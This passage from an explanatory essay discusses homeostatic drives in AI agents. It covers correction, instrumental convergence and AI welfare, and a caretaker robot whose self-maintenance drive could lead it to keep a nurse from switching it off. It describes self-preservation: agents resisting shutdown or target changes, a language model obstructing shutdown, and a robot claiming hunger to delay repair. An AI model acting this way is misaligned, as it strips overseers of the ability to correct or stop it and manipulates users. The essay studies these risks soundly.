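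They concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also suggest that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities, and they expect an agent that has experienced irreversible harm to be wary of drastic actions. That wariness could make it careful with its surroundings, but also more determined to avoid being shut down.

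Pihlakas is more optimistic about correction. He thinks a homeostatic agent should assume that people may change its targets, and that it has no strong reason to prevent this once its needs are met. But suppose an agent has the 100 paperclips it is meant to have, and learns that its target will drop to 50. If it judges the change by its current target, it expects to end up 50 short and has a reason to prevent the change. If it instead judges its success by whatever target applies at the time, it has a reason to seek a target that is easy to meet. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes nor to bring them about, and says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

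Critics of self-preservation drives sometimes contrast agents that have them with agents for which survival is only a means to a goal. But according to a familiar argument, known as instrumental convergence, survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad challenges this argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. If he is right, an agent without a survival drive may often have little reason to protect itself, and adding such a drive would make a bigger difference than if the argument held.

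Language models have no energy level or damage to regulate, so if one obstructs a shutdown, homeostatic drives can't be the cause. Leaving drives out would then not be enough to make an agent safe. This would weaken the case against drives, though they could still add to the resistance. The model might also have obstructed the shutdown only because it was told to finish its task. To find out what a drive adds, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without one, under the same clear instruction to allow shutdown.

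### Whether such an agent could suffer

If regulated needs gave an agent feelings, leaving those needs unmet would matter morally. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness brings moral status, the potential for suffering and perhaps rights. An agent's welfare could also become a safety problem, because if people granted AI systems rights, they might be unable to switch off systems that acted against human interests.

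Training could involve a great deal of deprivation. In Yoshida and Man's experiment on a row of five squares, each run lasted a million steps, and an unfed Partner survived for about 333 steps. If the Possessor never learned to help, the Partner could starve to death around 3,000 times in a single run.

There is little reason to think these small programs suffer, since "starvation" in them only means that a number has dropped below −1. Seth thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Damasio similarly holds that a system needs a metabolism to have anything at stake.

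But this reply gets weaker as machines become more like living things. If only a living, vulnerable body allows good choices, engineers who want a machine that chooses well may have to build one that can suffer. People who think simulated variables are enough can avoid more of the problem, because they don't need to imitate life. They could also keep an agent close to its set points once it is in use, although it might still need some deviations to learn how to correct them.

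Seth warns that machines that only seem conscious can also do harm, because people who believe their AI companions have feelings are open to exploitation. A robot that says it is hungry might get its owner to delay a repair, whether or not it feels anything.

### Whose needs the agent regulates

Mathematically, the variables that a homeostatic agent regulates don't have to be its own. Pihlakas's formula can include the agent's effects on people and its surroundings as well as its own needs. A robot that looks after an elderly man could have a drive that depends on whether he has had enough to drink and whether his room is warm. It would still recharge its battery, because it needs power to bring him water.

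Suppose a nurse arrives to take over and wants to switch the robot off. If the robot's only drive is to see the man's needs met, it loses nothing by being switched off, because the nurse will bring him the water. But if the robot has a drive to keep itself running, the nurse's help doesn't satisfy that drive.

If the man is thirsty and no one is there to take over, the first robot also has a reason to stay on. A designer who still wants it to obey a shutdown order would need to add a separate rule or objective. Pihlakas suggests an objective such as being agreeable to the operators, while allowing the agent to offer a few honest counterarguments.

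Regulating someone else's needs also has dangers. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta mention an AI that gains by overfeeding a person or making them excessively happy. A set point can discourage this if the robot loses points when the man drinks too much as well as too little. But the robot may measure his needs badly. He may also disagree with the set points someone else chose for him, or sometimes prefer to go without the drink.

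A designer can also combine the two kinds of drive, as Yoshida and Man did, but must then decide how much each one counts. With their weight of 0.5, a robot as short of energy as its patient would meet its own needs first. If experiments showed that a robot chose better when it had a drive to maintain itself, the designer would have to weigh that benefit against the reason the drive gives the robot to keep the nurse from switching it off.
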